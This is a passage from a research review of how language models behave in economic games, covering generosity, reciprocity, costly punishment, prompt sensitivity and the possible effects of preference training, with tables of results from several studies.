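| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 54 | 45 | 52 |
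| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 | No estimate | No estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People | 0.42 | 0.49 | | | |

Eight of the nine models with an estimate had an α at least three times the human value, which Cook and colleagues took from a meta-analysis, though the estimate for Llama 4 Scout is very imprecise. The ninth, Llama 4 Maverick, had an α below the human value. Cook and colleagues couldn't estimate parameters for Gemma 3 because it so consistently offered nothing.

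Cook and colleagues don't say whether they also switched the Greek letters for the human values, but both values are below 0.5, so the result of the comparison is the same either way.

Any α above 0.5 makes an equal split the best choice, and raising it further only makes other offers rarer, so a higher α doesn't always mean a larger gift. By these estimates, Phi 4 is about 1.9 times as likely to split equally as to offer 40 percent, and OLMo 2 is about 5.5 times as likely.

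### The same game in disguise

Several models offered far less as advisers (see the table). But the adviser prompt also reminded the model that Player A wanted as many points as possible, so the models may have been following instructions.

Cook and colleagues also disguised the game, which they call prompt masking. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount of p. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The incentives are the same as before, since the trader earns the most by offering no discount.

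Both Llama 4 models' answers fell to zero in the currency versions. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 usually offered about half in the undisguised game, but in two versions about a rent reduction, OLMo 2 averaged 22 and 6 percent and Phi 4 averaged 16 and 6 percent. However, one of these versions calls for a forecast instead of a choice, because the question is how large a reduction a tenant should expect. The disguise also didn't always work, as Phi 4 still suggested a discount of about half to someone selling leftover yen to a friend or an acquaintance.

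Cook and colleagues think the disguises work partly because they keep models from recalling academic research on these games. Phi 4's explanation for one offer of 40 percent was that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. That is a good reason in an ultimatum game, but in this game the first player lost nothing if the offer was refused.

The disguises also changed who owned the money. In the undisguised game, the pot belongs to nobody until a player divides it, while the trader already owns the currency and the landlord is charging a fair market rent. A model that respects such claims would give less in these versions without being more selfish. Giving less for this reason would show sensitivity to entitlement, which is close to desert, but the experiment can't separate it from the other effects of the disguise.

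### When the other player can refuse

In the ultimatum game, both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer, so a proposer may make a generous offer just to avoid rejection. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to propose how to split sums of $10 to $10,000, either for themselves or as advisers to a person. In separate prompts, the models stated the smallest share a responder should accept.

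| Model | Average offer (%) | Smallest acceptable share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9 | 36.3 |

People typically offer 40 to 50 percent of the amount being divided. Araujo and Uhlig classify play as payoff-maximizing, human-like or altruistic, with altruistic offers giving away considerably more than half. GPT-5 mini came closest to maximizing its payoff, and the two smallest models were the most altruistic on average.

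But the same model could switch between these kinds of play. With $10 to divide and another AI as the responder, Llama 3.3 offered about 92 percent when playing for itself and about 20 percent when advising a person. Three of the other models also offered less as advisers. So a model's generosity in its own games may not carry over to its advice. These prompts are better evidence for this than Cook and colleagues' adviser prompt because they didn't tell the model to maximize anyone's payoff.

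"Altruistic" may be the wrong word for these offers, because many of the models' explanations described a large offer as the safest way to avoid rejection. Mistral, for example, recommended keeping $1 and giving $9 to an AI responder to maximize the chance of getting anything. In the abstract of a later version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the offers that seem altruistic reflect the risk of rejection. They also warn that such explanations don't reliably reveal what produced an offer.

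Einwiller and colleagues found that Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and an older Llama model often gave away most of the money in the dictator game. The recipient can't refuse in this game, so the risk of rejection can't explain all of the models' generosity.

Araujo and Uhlig also report that all six models gave up a large part of what they could have earned, though not always by being too generous. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a person would accept any offer of at least 25 percent. On that assumption, GPT-5 mini lost about 60 percent of its possible earnings when it played for itself against a person. It was the least generous of the six, so it must have lost most of this by offering too little.

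Comparing offers in the dictator and ultimatum games helps to separate generosity from caution. Recipients can't reject an offer in the dictator game, so any extra amount offered in the ultimatum game is probably meant to avoid rejection. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games on ten models with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees.

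Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and, except at the highest stake, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer.

Polachek and colleagues interpret this as weak strategic reasoning, which may be right, but the wording of the prompts could also have contributed. They adapted the instructions from an experiment in India in which proposers were told that the smallest possible offer would leave them with the most money. The case for a small offer is longer in the ultimatum prompt than in the dictator prompt, which could have pushed ultimatum offers down.

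The same advice probably lowered human offers too, since the people in the Indian experiment offered 19 percent on average, less than half of what people usually offer. Despite this advice, GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 37 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 offered about as much as the people in the experiment, while DeepSeek-R1 offered 4 percent and gave almost nothing in the dictator game. So models can be far more or far less generous than people under nearly identical instructions.

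Polachek and colleagues also varied the proposer's wealth. Some people in the Indian experiment had earned money in an earlier task, 493 rupees on average, and this had no significant effect on their offers. When told that they already had 493 rupees, nine of the ten models tended to offer less. Need doesn't easily explain this, because a richer proposer needs the money less and should, if anything, give more. It doesn't test desert either, because the models weren't told that the proposer had earned the 493 rupees, and the sum to be divided was still a windfall.

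### How much the wording matters

GPT-5.1 offered six times as much on average in this experiment as GPT-5 mini did in Araujo and Uhlig's. The difference may come from the models, but the prompts also differed, and several experiments show that small changes in a prompt can alter how much a model gives.

Einwiller and colleagues tested this most systematically. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game and ran each ten times per setting, varying the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message). An equal split was the most typical result throughout.

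DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku usually kept to the same split when the amount or unit changed, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic. It gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", though both names refer to the same currency. It also became more generous as the amount grew, while people tend to become less generous.

Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. A longer prompt that DeepSeek uses for its chatbot made several models more generous, including models from other companies. A company could therefore change how its assistant divides money, perhaps unintentionally, without retraining it.

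Models can still offer more than people do when told to respond as a human would. Both of Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum game prompts opened with that instruction, and one repeated it at the end. The repetition alone raised offers in seven of the ten models, several of which were already offering more than people did.

Cook and colleagues gave models 60 detailed personas, each with an age, a job and a home town, and only Gemma 3's offers depended much on which persona it had. Ma (2026) likewise found, in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, that assigning models human-like personas did not make them give as people do. How closely a model matched people varied with the model and the prompt, in no clear pattern.

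In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models gave more under induced sadness than in a neutral condition, as people do. Models that did not reason before answering responded less consistently.

A single percentage from one of these games therefore describes only how one model responds to a particular prompt. The tendency toward an equal split in the dictator game is more reliable than any exact figure, because Einwiller and colleagues found it across many wordings and Cook and colleagues found it in most of their models. But the exceptions are large, so it would be wrong to say that language models in general are more generous than people.

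### What people expect of a model that acts for them

If someone lets a model divide money on their behalf, the model could copy what people usually do or follow what people consider right. Niszczota and Antoniou found that these differ. They asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate every whole-pound split of £10 in a dictator game. The dictator was a person for half of the participants and a language model acting for a person for the other half. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate.

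An equal split received the highest average rating in both groups. A model that gives half of a windfall therefore follows the human norm, even though people give much less.

Niszczota and Antoniou describe a simple formula for this gap between norm and behavior, in which people pay a psychological cost for falling short of a norm. For a dictator who gives a share c of the money, when the norm is c*, the value of giving less than the norm is

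(1 − c) − γ(c* − c)²

where γ measures how much the dictator cares about the norm. The best choice is c = c* − 1/(2γ), or zero if that is negative. With a norm of one half, a dictator with a γ of 2.3 gives 28 percent and one with a γ of 10 gives 45 percent. On this account, a generous model is one that follows the norm more strictly than people do.

The formula also shows why the earned-money game matters. If the norm falls to 20 percent because the dictator worked for the money, the stricter dictator cuts their gift from 45 to 15 percent. That is a larger drop than the other dictator can make, since their gift falls from 28 percent to nothing. A very generous model could therefore be highly sensitive to desert, provided it recognizes that the norm has changed. (The 20 percent is only an illustration.)

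Participants also held models to a somewhat higher standard than people. They rated every split that gave the recipient £7 or less, including the equal split, as less appropriate when a model made it. The gap was largest for a gift of £4, at about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nearly twice as many participants gave the top rating to handing over the full £10 when the dictator was a model.

A second experiment used the ultimatum game with 1,505 Americans. Participants found it more acceptable to reject a model's offer than a person's, mainly when the offer gave the responder more than half. They did not object to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

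These are the views of observers, who had no money at stake in the split itself. A person whose own £10 the model is dividing might well want it to keep more for them, but the study did not include such people.

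## Whether models repay help and punish unfairness

A model that gives half of a windfall to a stranger might give just as much to someone who has helped or cheated it, so its generosity is little evidence of reciprocity. Repayment and punishment need separate tests because a model can return every favor without ever punishing anyone, or do the reverse.

### Repaying a favor

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, gave GPT-4 a set of games that the economists Charness and Rabin designed for people. In one game, the model plays B and chooses whether player A gets 400 or 750 points. B gets 400 points either way.

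In the plain version of this game, A makes no choice. In the favor version, A could have taken 750 points and left B with nothing, but let B choose instead. In the selfish version, A could have accepted 550 points each but refused, which leaves B with at most 400. Compared with the plain version, a player B who repays help should be more generous after the favor, and one who punishes selfishness should be less generous after the selfish move.

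The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the generous option in this game and two similar ones.

| B's options (the generous one is second) | A had no say | After a favor | After a selfish move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 each, or 750 for A and 400 for B | 87% | 47% | 33% |
| 400 each, or 750 for A and 375 for B | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 for A and 800 for B, or 400 each | 87% | 20% | 7% |

GPT-4 was less generous after player A had done it a favor than when A had done nothing. In the first game, 94 percent of people chose the generous option after the same favor. Leng and Yuan report a figure of about 20 percent for GPT-4 in their text, but their table implies 47 percent. They concluded that GPT-4 penalized bad conduct more consistently than it rewarded good conduct, and suspected that it had trouble working out A's intentions.

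In a later version of the paper, Leng and Yuan tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 and reached a more favorable conclusion. Seven of the eight were more generous to a player who had helped them than to one who had misbehaved. The gap was largest for the two GPT models and was as large as 20 percentage points for some of the others. Only Mistral 7B, a small model, showed no significant difference.

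The conclusion changed partly because the later version compares generosity after help with generosity after misbehavior, instead of comparing each with a game in which A had no say. By that standard, even the old GPT-4 answers look reciprocal, at 47 against 33 percent in the first game and 20 against 7 percent in the third. But each gap of about 13 points is probably a difference of only two answers, since all the percentages in the old table are multiples of one fifteenth and so probably come from 15 answers each.

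Leng and Yuan also used a newer GPT-4, different payoffs and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, any of which could have made the models more reciprocal. The later results are good evidence that models respond to how another player has behaved, but weaker evidence that they repay help, because a model that was only less generous after misbehavior would produce the same gap.

Several models also responded about as strongly to a player who had helped or harmed someone else as to one who had helped or harmed the model itself. People usually care more about what was done to them. A model that responds equally in both cases is treating good conduct as deserving a reward from anyone, which is closer to desert than to returning a favor.

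### The trust game

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), Ou, Eikmans and colleagues ran the trust game on ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in the winter of 2023–24, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Both players started with 12 points. The investor could send the trustee 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent.

In a single-round trust game, the models sent about half of their points, as people did. As trustees, they returned between 23 and 32 percent of what they held, while people returned 17 percent. In the first round of a six-round game, ChatGPT-4 returned 51 percent, people returned 34 percent, and Claude and Bard returned 17 to 21 percent.

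A preference for equality can look like repayment here. A trustee who only wanted both players to end up with the same amount would return 33 percent after receiving a transfer of 4 points, 44 percent after 8 and 50 percent after 12.

Players' adjustments from round to round are more informative. When a human trustee returned 10 percentage points more, the human investor sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly adjusted as investors, and Claude sent less after a generous return. Trustees adjusted less than investors did. When the investor sent 10 points more, human trustees adjusted their returns by about 3 percentage points, Claude by about 1 and Bard by about 0.3. These patterns changed when a die roll could end the game early, and Ou and colleagues conclude that the models' adjustments were more or less random.

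The design probably made the models look less reciprocal than they were. Each model wrote both players' moves for five games of six rounds in a single request, so it had no partner to respond to. The human data also came from only 82 participants, all of them women.

### Cooperating with those who cooperate

The prisoner's dilemma is a simpler game, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In one common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors.

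When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. The best-known way is tit for tat, where a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The table shows what different pairs earn over ten rounds.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 30 | 30 |
| Tit for tat | Tit for tat | 30 | 30 |
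| Always cooperates | Always defects | 0 | 50 |
| Tit for tat | Always defects | 9 | 14 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 10 | 10 |

With a cooperative partner, a player who always cooperates looks exactly like one who plays tit for tat. They differ only when the partner defects. One can therefore measure reciprocity as

P(cooperate after the partner cooperated) − P(cooperate after the partner defected)

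This difference is 100 points for tit for tat, and zero for both a player who always cooperates and one who always defects. The first of these two players is much kinder than the second, but neither is reciprocal, because nothing the partner does affects their choices.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public-goods games. Cooperation across these ten ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso sometimes presents these as prisoner's dilemma rates, but according to the methods section, they pool all ten games. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 percent of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

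The conditional rates say more about reciprocity.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7.7 |
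| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

The most cooperative models here are strongly reciprocal, and none cooperates unconditionally. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated less than 5 percent of the time right after its partner defected, although one of Affonso's illustrations shows it doing so. GPT-5 Nano almost always defects, whatever its partner does. Even more strangely, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated somewhat more often with partners who had just defected than with those who had just cooperated.

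### The last round

Cooperation in a repeated game can be repayment for a partner's earlier help, but it can also be an investment, since a partner who plays tit for tat will return it. The last round separates these motives because cooperating then brings no later benefit. Affonso told the models how many rounds there would be, so they could tell which was the last.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped completely. These models seem to have cooperated for the sake of future rounds, so the large differences in the table overstate how willing they are to repay a partner.

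Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent typically for people. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be an end in itself for this model, though possibly the model just doesn't reason backward from the last round.

A simpler explanation is that the model kept responding to its partner's previous move as it had in earlier rounds. It usually cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its partner defected. If partners cooperated in about 60 percent of ninth rounds, those rates would produce 57 percent cooperation in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 would then have repaid cooperation even when it had nothing to gain, which would be the clearest case of positive reciprocity in any of these experiments. Breaking down the last round by the partner's previous move would test this explanation.

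The overall cooperation rates are harder to compare because the models did not all face the same partners. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another as well as programmed opponents, while nine larger ones played only programmed opponents, once per pairing. A strict reciprocator will cooperate less if more of its partners defect. The small Claude Haiku models cooperated 39 to 40 percent of the time, and the larger Claude models 69 to 72 percent. The difference in partners could explain part of this gap, which Affonso attributes to capability.

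It can't explain GPT-5 Nano's results, because that model defected even after its partner had cooperated. Not all of OpenAI's newer models cooperated so rarely. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. Affonso thinks the differences between developers come from their alignment training, but this kind of comparison can't establish that.

### Reasoning and the common pot

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models contribute less to public goods than models that don't reason. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four pairs of models, each with one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. In their public-goods game, each of four players had 100 points and could contribute all of them or none. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the players. Each model made this decision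 100 times and also made 100 decisions in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Without / with reasoning | Contributes to the public good | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% / 20% | 95% / 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 2% | 96% / 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99% / 93% | 100% / 96% |

The models in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out its reasoning before it answered. It contributed 96 percent of the time without written steps and 33 percent of the time with 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again had a similar effect, although the request may also imply that the first answer was wrong.

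These games lasted one round, so players had no earlier behavior to reciprocate. A model that contributes nothing may be selfish, or it may be a conditional cooperator that predicts the others will contribute nothing.

Li and Shirado therefore ran a version with ten rounds and different mixtures of GPT-4o and o1. Groups of four GPT-4o players contributed almost all the time, while groups of four o1 players contributed about 20 percent of the time and earned less than a fifth as much.

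In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less over time, and its contributions fell faster when the group had more o1 players. The o1 players contributed more when they played with GPT-4o. In groups with two of each, contributions started at about 58 percent and ended below 50 percent. Both models were thus conditional cooperators to some degree, even though GPT-4o began as a near-universal contributor and o1 mostly as a free rider.

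In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a longer game with rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Before contributing, each copy joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the result among that group's members only. Members of the sanctioning group got 20 more tokens to keep or spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from another member.

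The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Free riders are players who contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Free riders | Joined the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 |
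| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

All five reasoning configurations contributed less on average than the four other models. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning each come from a single run, so they are less certain than the rest.

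People's contributions in ordinary public-goods games start fairly high and then fall, which conditional cooperation explains well. Contributions by o1-mini also collapsed over time, but apparently for a different reason. In one round, it noted that other players had been contributing around 10 tokens. A conditional cooperator would have contributed about the same, but o1-mini decided to contribute nothing because that would earn it the most.

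At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini gave around 10 tokens every round regardless of the outcome, which is more generous than free riding but no more reciprocal. Llama's steady contributions are ambiguous because the all-Llama group had no free riders, so the results don't show how Llama would respond to one.

The reasoning models in both studies are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer results suggest that reasoning does not necessarily reduce cooperation. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 percent of the time with extended thinking and 40 percent without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 percent of the time with it and 28.5 percent without. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation rate also hardly changed in Li and Shirado's study. The large drops may therefore reflect how developers trained particular models to reason, or how those models interpreted the goal of the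 game.

### Punishing at a cost

Defecting against a defector punishes it but usually also earns the punisher more than cooperating would, so negative reciprocity is clearer when a player gives something up to punish. Researchers distinguish second-party punishment, in which the victim gives something up to punish the offender, from third-party punishment, in which an uninvolved observer does.

In a 2023 experiment by Leng and Yuan, GPT-4 did not give up points to punish a player who had treated it unfairly. In four of the games, player A had passed up an outcome worth 750 points to each player. GPT-4, as player B, could then accept a split of 800 points for A and 200 for itself, or leave A with nothing and lose between 50 and 200 of its own points. It accepted the split every time. The negative reciprocity that Leng and Yuan reported therefore consisted mostly of withholding generosity.

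This changed when the researchers told GPT-4 that A belonged to a different group. It then punished A in 47 to 67 percent of its answers in three of the four games, although A had done the same thing.

Li and Shirado tested second-party and third-party punishment. In the second-party game, the model had given its partner 50 points and received none in return. In the third-party game, one player had taken points from another, gaining 30 while the victim lost 50. In both games, the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. The researchers also asked the model for the smallest offer it would accept in an ultimatum game.

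| Without / with reasoning | Smallest acceptable offer | Punishes as victim | Punishes as observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 10% / 7% | 13% / 4% | 98% / 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 9% / 8% | 100% / 74% | 100% / 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 10% / 22% | 90% / 79% | 95% / 100% |

Reasoning made the OpenAI and Google models punish less in all three games. It made DeepSeek and Claude punish less in the game where the model was the victim, but more in the other two.

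The largest gap in the table is between GPT-4o as a victim and GPT-4o as an observer, but the two games involved different offenses. The partner in the second-party game failed to give, while the offender in the third-party game took something and destroyed 20 points in the process. Most people would consider taking worse than failing to give, so GPT-4o may have been responding to the offense rather than to who suffered from it. Li and Shirado had no human participants, so it is unclear whether people would have shown the same gap.

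In the sanctioning game, every model used more rewards than punishments, while people did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether models understand deterrence.

The four models without reasoning produced no free riders, so they had little to punish. Where free riders were common, as in the o1-mini groups, most players chose the group without sanctions, which did not allow punishment. A punishment also destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, whereas a reward moves one token from one player to another. A model aiming for a higher total number of tokens would therefore prefer rewards even if it fully understood deterrence.

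### Observers who punish more than people do

*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison with people, suggests the opposite. It compared 4,068 agents based on four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) with 1,159 adults, over 796,100 decisions in total.

In each round, two players had earned 30 points together, and one of them, the divider, chose a split between 15:15 and 20:10. The participant, an observer with 10 points, could accept the split or pay to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The price ranged from 0 to 9 points, and the other player's share stayed the same either way. Participants went through all 60 combinations of split and price, with a new pair of players each time.

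All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, about 35 times for GPT-3.5 and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

People punished less as the price of punishing rose. The models were less sensitive to the price, and GPT-3.5 punished more as it rose. Wu and colleagues estimated how much the price contributed to each group's decisions, using a technique that divides a prediction among the factors behind it. A negative estimate means that the price reduced punishment.

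| | Contribution of price |
|---|---|
| People | −0.286 |
| o3-mini | −0.229 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.182 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.091 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.142 |

The two reasoning models behaved more like people than the other two did. Some insensitivity is to be expected, because the points are worth nothing to a model. But the human participants spent their points sparingly even though each was worth only one hundredth of a yuan.

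The models punished more than people overall, but the size of the offense affected them less. People punished more as the split became more unequal. Models rarely punished a 15:15 split, but punished a 16:14 split nearly as readily as a 20:10 one. They therefore reacted more strongly than people to a slightly unequal split, and underweighted the difference between a slight wrong and a more serious one.

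These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that models neglect wrongdoing. The models gave up some of their own points to take everything from an unfair divider who had kept 16 points out of 30. If they were reluctant to let bad conduct affect what someone receives, they would have let the divider keep those points.

The models' refusal to pass over a smoker for a kidney must then have a more specific cause. The smoker harmed nobody else, and missing out on a kidney is far worse than losing 16 points. Another possibility is that the models in the punishment game were enforcing equality rather than responding to blame, which would explain why the size of the offense mattered so little. A model with a strong preference for equal treatment could both punish every unequal split and give two patients the same chance of a kidney.

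Part of the models' severity came from a question about emotion. Before deciding, participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant they found the division and how intense the feeling was. When Wu and colleagues dropped this question, people and models both punished less, and the drop was larger for three of the four models than for people. Wu and colleagues conclude that models use something like emotion to guide their decisions. But asking participants how they felt about an unfair split may also have suggested that they should be upset by it.

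### What the personas change

Each of the 4,068 agents was one of the four models playing a human participant. The prompt gave the participant's age, gender and scores on five psychological measures, including sensitivity to injustice, emotional reactivity and symptoms of depression. The results therefore describe how the models behave when imitating particular people, and the same models might act differently as ordinary assistants.

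A persona could affect punishment directly. Telling a model that it scores high on sensitivity to injustice more or less instructs it to punish, and a list of emotional traits may make emotion seem relevant to the task. The personas also make the sample look larger than it is, because the 1,017 agents based on DeepSeek-R1 are one model with 1,017 different prompts. The study's very small p-values are therefore weak evidence of how other models would behave.

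Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment without personas and report that the agents with personas were more like people in how their emotion ratings related to their decisions. This suggests that the personas reduced the difference between models and people rather than causing it, so an ordinary assistant might punish at least as readily as one with a persona. However, the reported comparison covers the overall pattern of ratings and decisions, so it doesn't directly show how often the models punish without a persona.

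## Whether preference training causes the difference

Hosseini and colleagues think preference training may reinforce models' tendency to give both kidney patients the same chance, and Affonso attributes differences in cooperation between developers' models to their alignment training. Neither study could test these explanations, because both used finished assistants. A test would have to compare a model with versions from earlier in its training.

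### How training could produce the gap

The causal claim is that raters, whether people or models applying written principles, tend to prefer answers that sound fair and avoid blaming anyone. On this account, training makes such answers more likely in allocation decisions too, even if no rater ever saw a case about who should get a kidney.

A formula discussed by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, shows how strong this effect can be. If π₀(x) is the probability of answer x before preference training and r(x) is its reward, the standard method aims for a new probability

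π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behavior.

Suppose a model starts with roughly the human distribution in the kidney case, choosing patient A 68 percent of the time, patient B 3 percent and chance 29 percent. If leaving the choice to chance earns 1 point more than picking either patient, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the weight on chance by e², or about 7.4. The model then chooses chance 75 percent of the time and A 24 percent. These rewards are invented, but they show that a moderate preference among raters could produce a gap as large as the one Hosseini and colleagues found.

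The same training has much less effect on how the model responds to desert. In the human survey, the share choosing A fell from 71 to 62 percent when B could not have known about the risk. If B's share stays at 3 percent, the reward above changes those figures to 27 and 19 percent, so the drop shrinks only from 9 points to about 7.5. Training would make a model substantially underweight desert only if raters favored chance so strongly that the model almost never chose A, or if they favored chance more when B was more to blame. A lower share for A after training is therefore not enough to show that training caused the model to underweight desert.

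### Other possible sources

The norm may already be in base models' training text. People often write about fairness more approvingly than they practice it, so a model could learn from that text alone that half is the right amount to give, or that past habits shouldn't decide who gets treatment.

But knowledge of the text can't determine a model's choices by itself. The revised version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) includes a test of four models from 2024 on Charness and Rabin's dictator games. The original experiment was almost certainly in every model's training data, yet Llama 3 chose more selfishly than the other three, which gave more weight to the total payoff. This is only weak evidence for an effect of preference training, since the models also learned from different text.

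A narrower version of this explanation is that models have learned medical ethics, which includes well-known arguments against ranking patients by past behavior. If so, models should disregard conduct when they allocate kidneys but not when they allocate money. This fits Lukk's finding that models gave less money to claimants who had brought their hardship on themselves. But the difference could also arise because money, unlike a kidney, can be divided.

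Reasoning could also explain the difference, but written reasoning can account for only a small part of it, because models usually left the kidney to chance even without it. Training a model to reason could still have changed the answers it gives when it doesn't write out its reasoning.

These explanations can be true together. Preference training might strengthen a norm that the model first learned from medical texts, for example.

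### Base models predict people better in repeated games

Shapira and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence that later training moves models away from human behavior in games. They compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and an "aligned" version from the same developer, meaning one that had been through later training, usually on example answers and then on preferences.

The researchers gave each model the rules of a game and a transcript that stopped just before a person made a decision, then recorded the probability the model assigned to each next word. If a model assigns "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, the predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 60 percent. The researchers correlated these predictions with what people did across the 10,050 decisions in repeated games, counting acceptance or cooperation as 1 and refusal as 0. The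 model with the higher correlation won the comparison, however small the margin.

| Task | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

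Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games, or nearly 10 to 1. The prompt format doesn't explain this result, because base models still won about 5 to 1 both when the two models received the same plain prompt and when they received the chat format that only the aligned model had been trained on.

Aligned models won in one-shot games and lotteries. They also won the first round of bargaining, 61 to 32, but lost the later rounds, 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment gives models a normative bias, meaning they predict what people approve of instead of what people do. On this account, aligned models predict well in simple, isolated decisions, where people mostly follow textbook theory, but miss the retaliation and reciprocity that develop over several rounds.

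The researchers didn't isolate reciprocity, however, or determine whether base models win because they track the history better. The pairs also aren't independent, since Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons, so the extremely small p-values overstate the certainty. Base models still won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families.

Predicting people's choices is also different from making the same choices. Someone who would never turn down $2 in an ultimatum game can still predict that many others will. A model could likewise learn to share more than people do and remain good at predicting how much people share.

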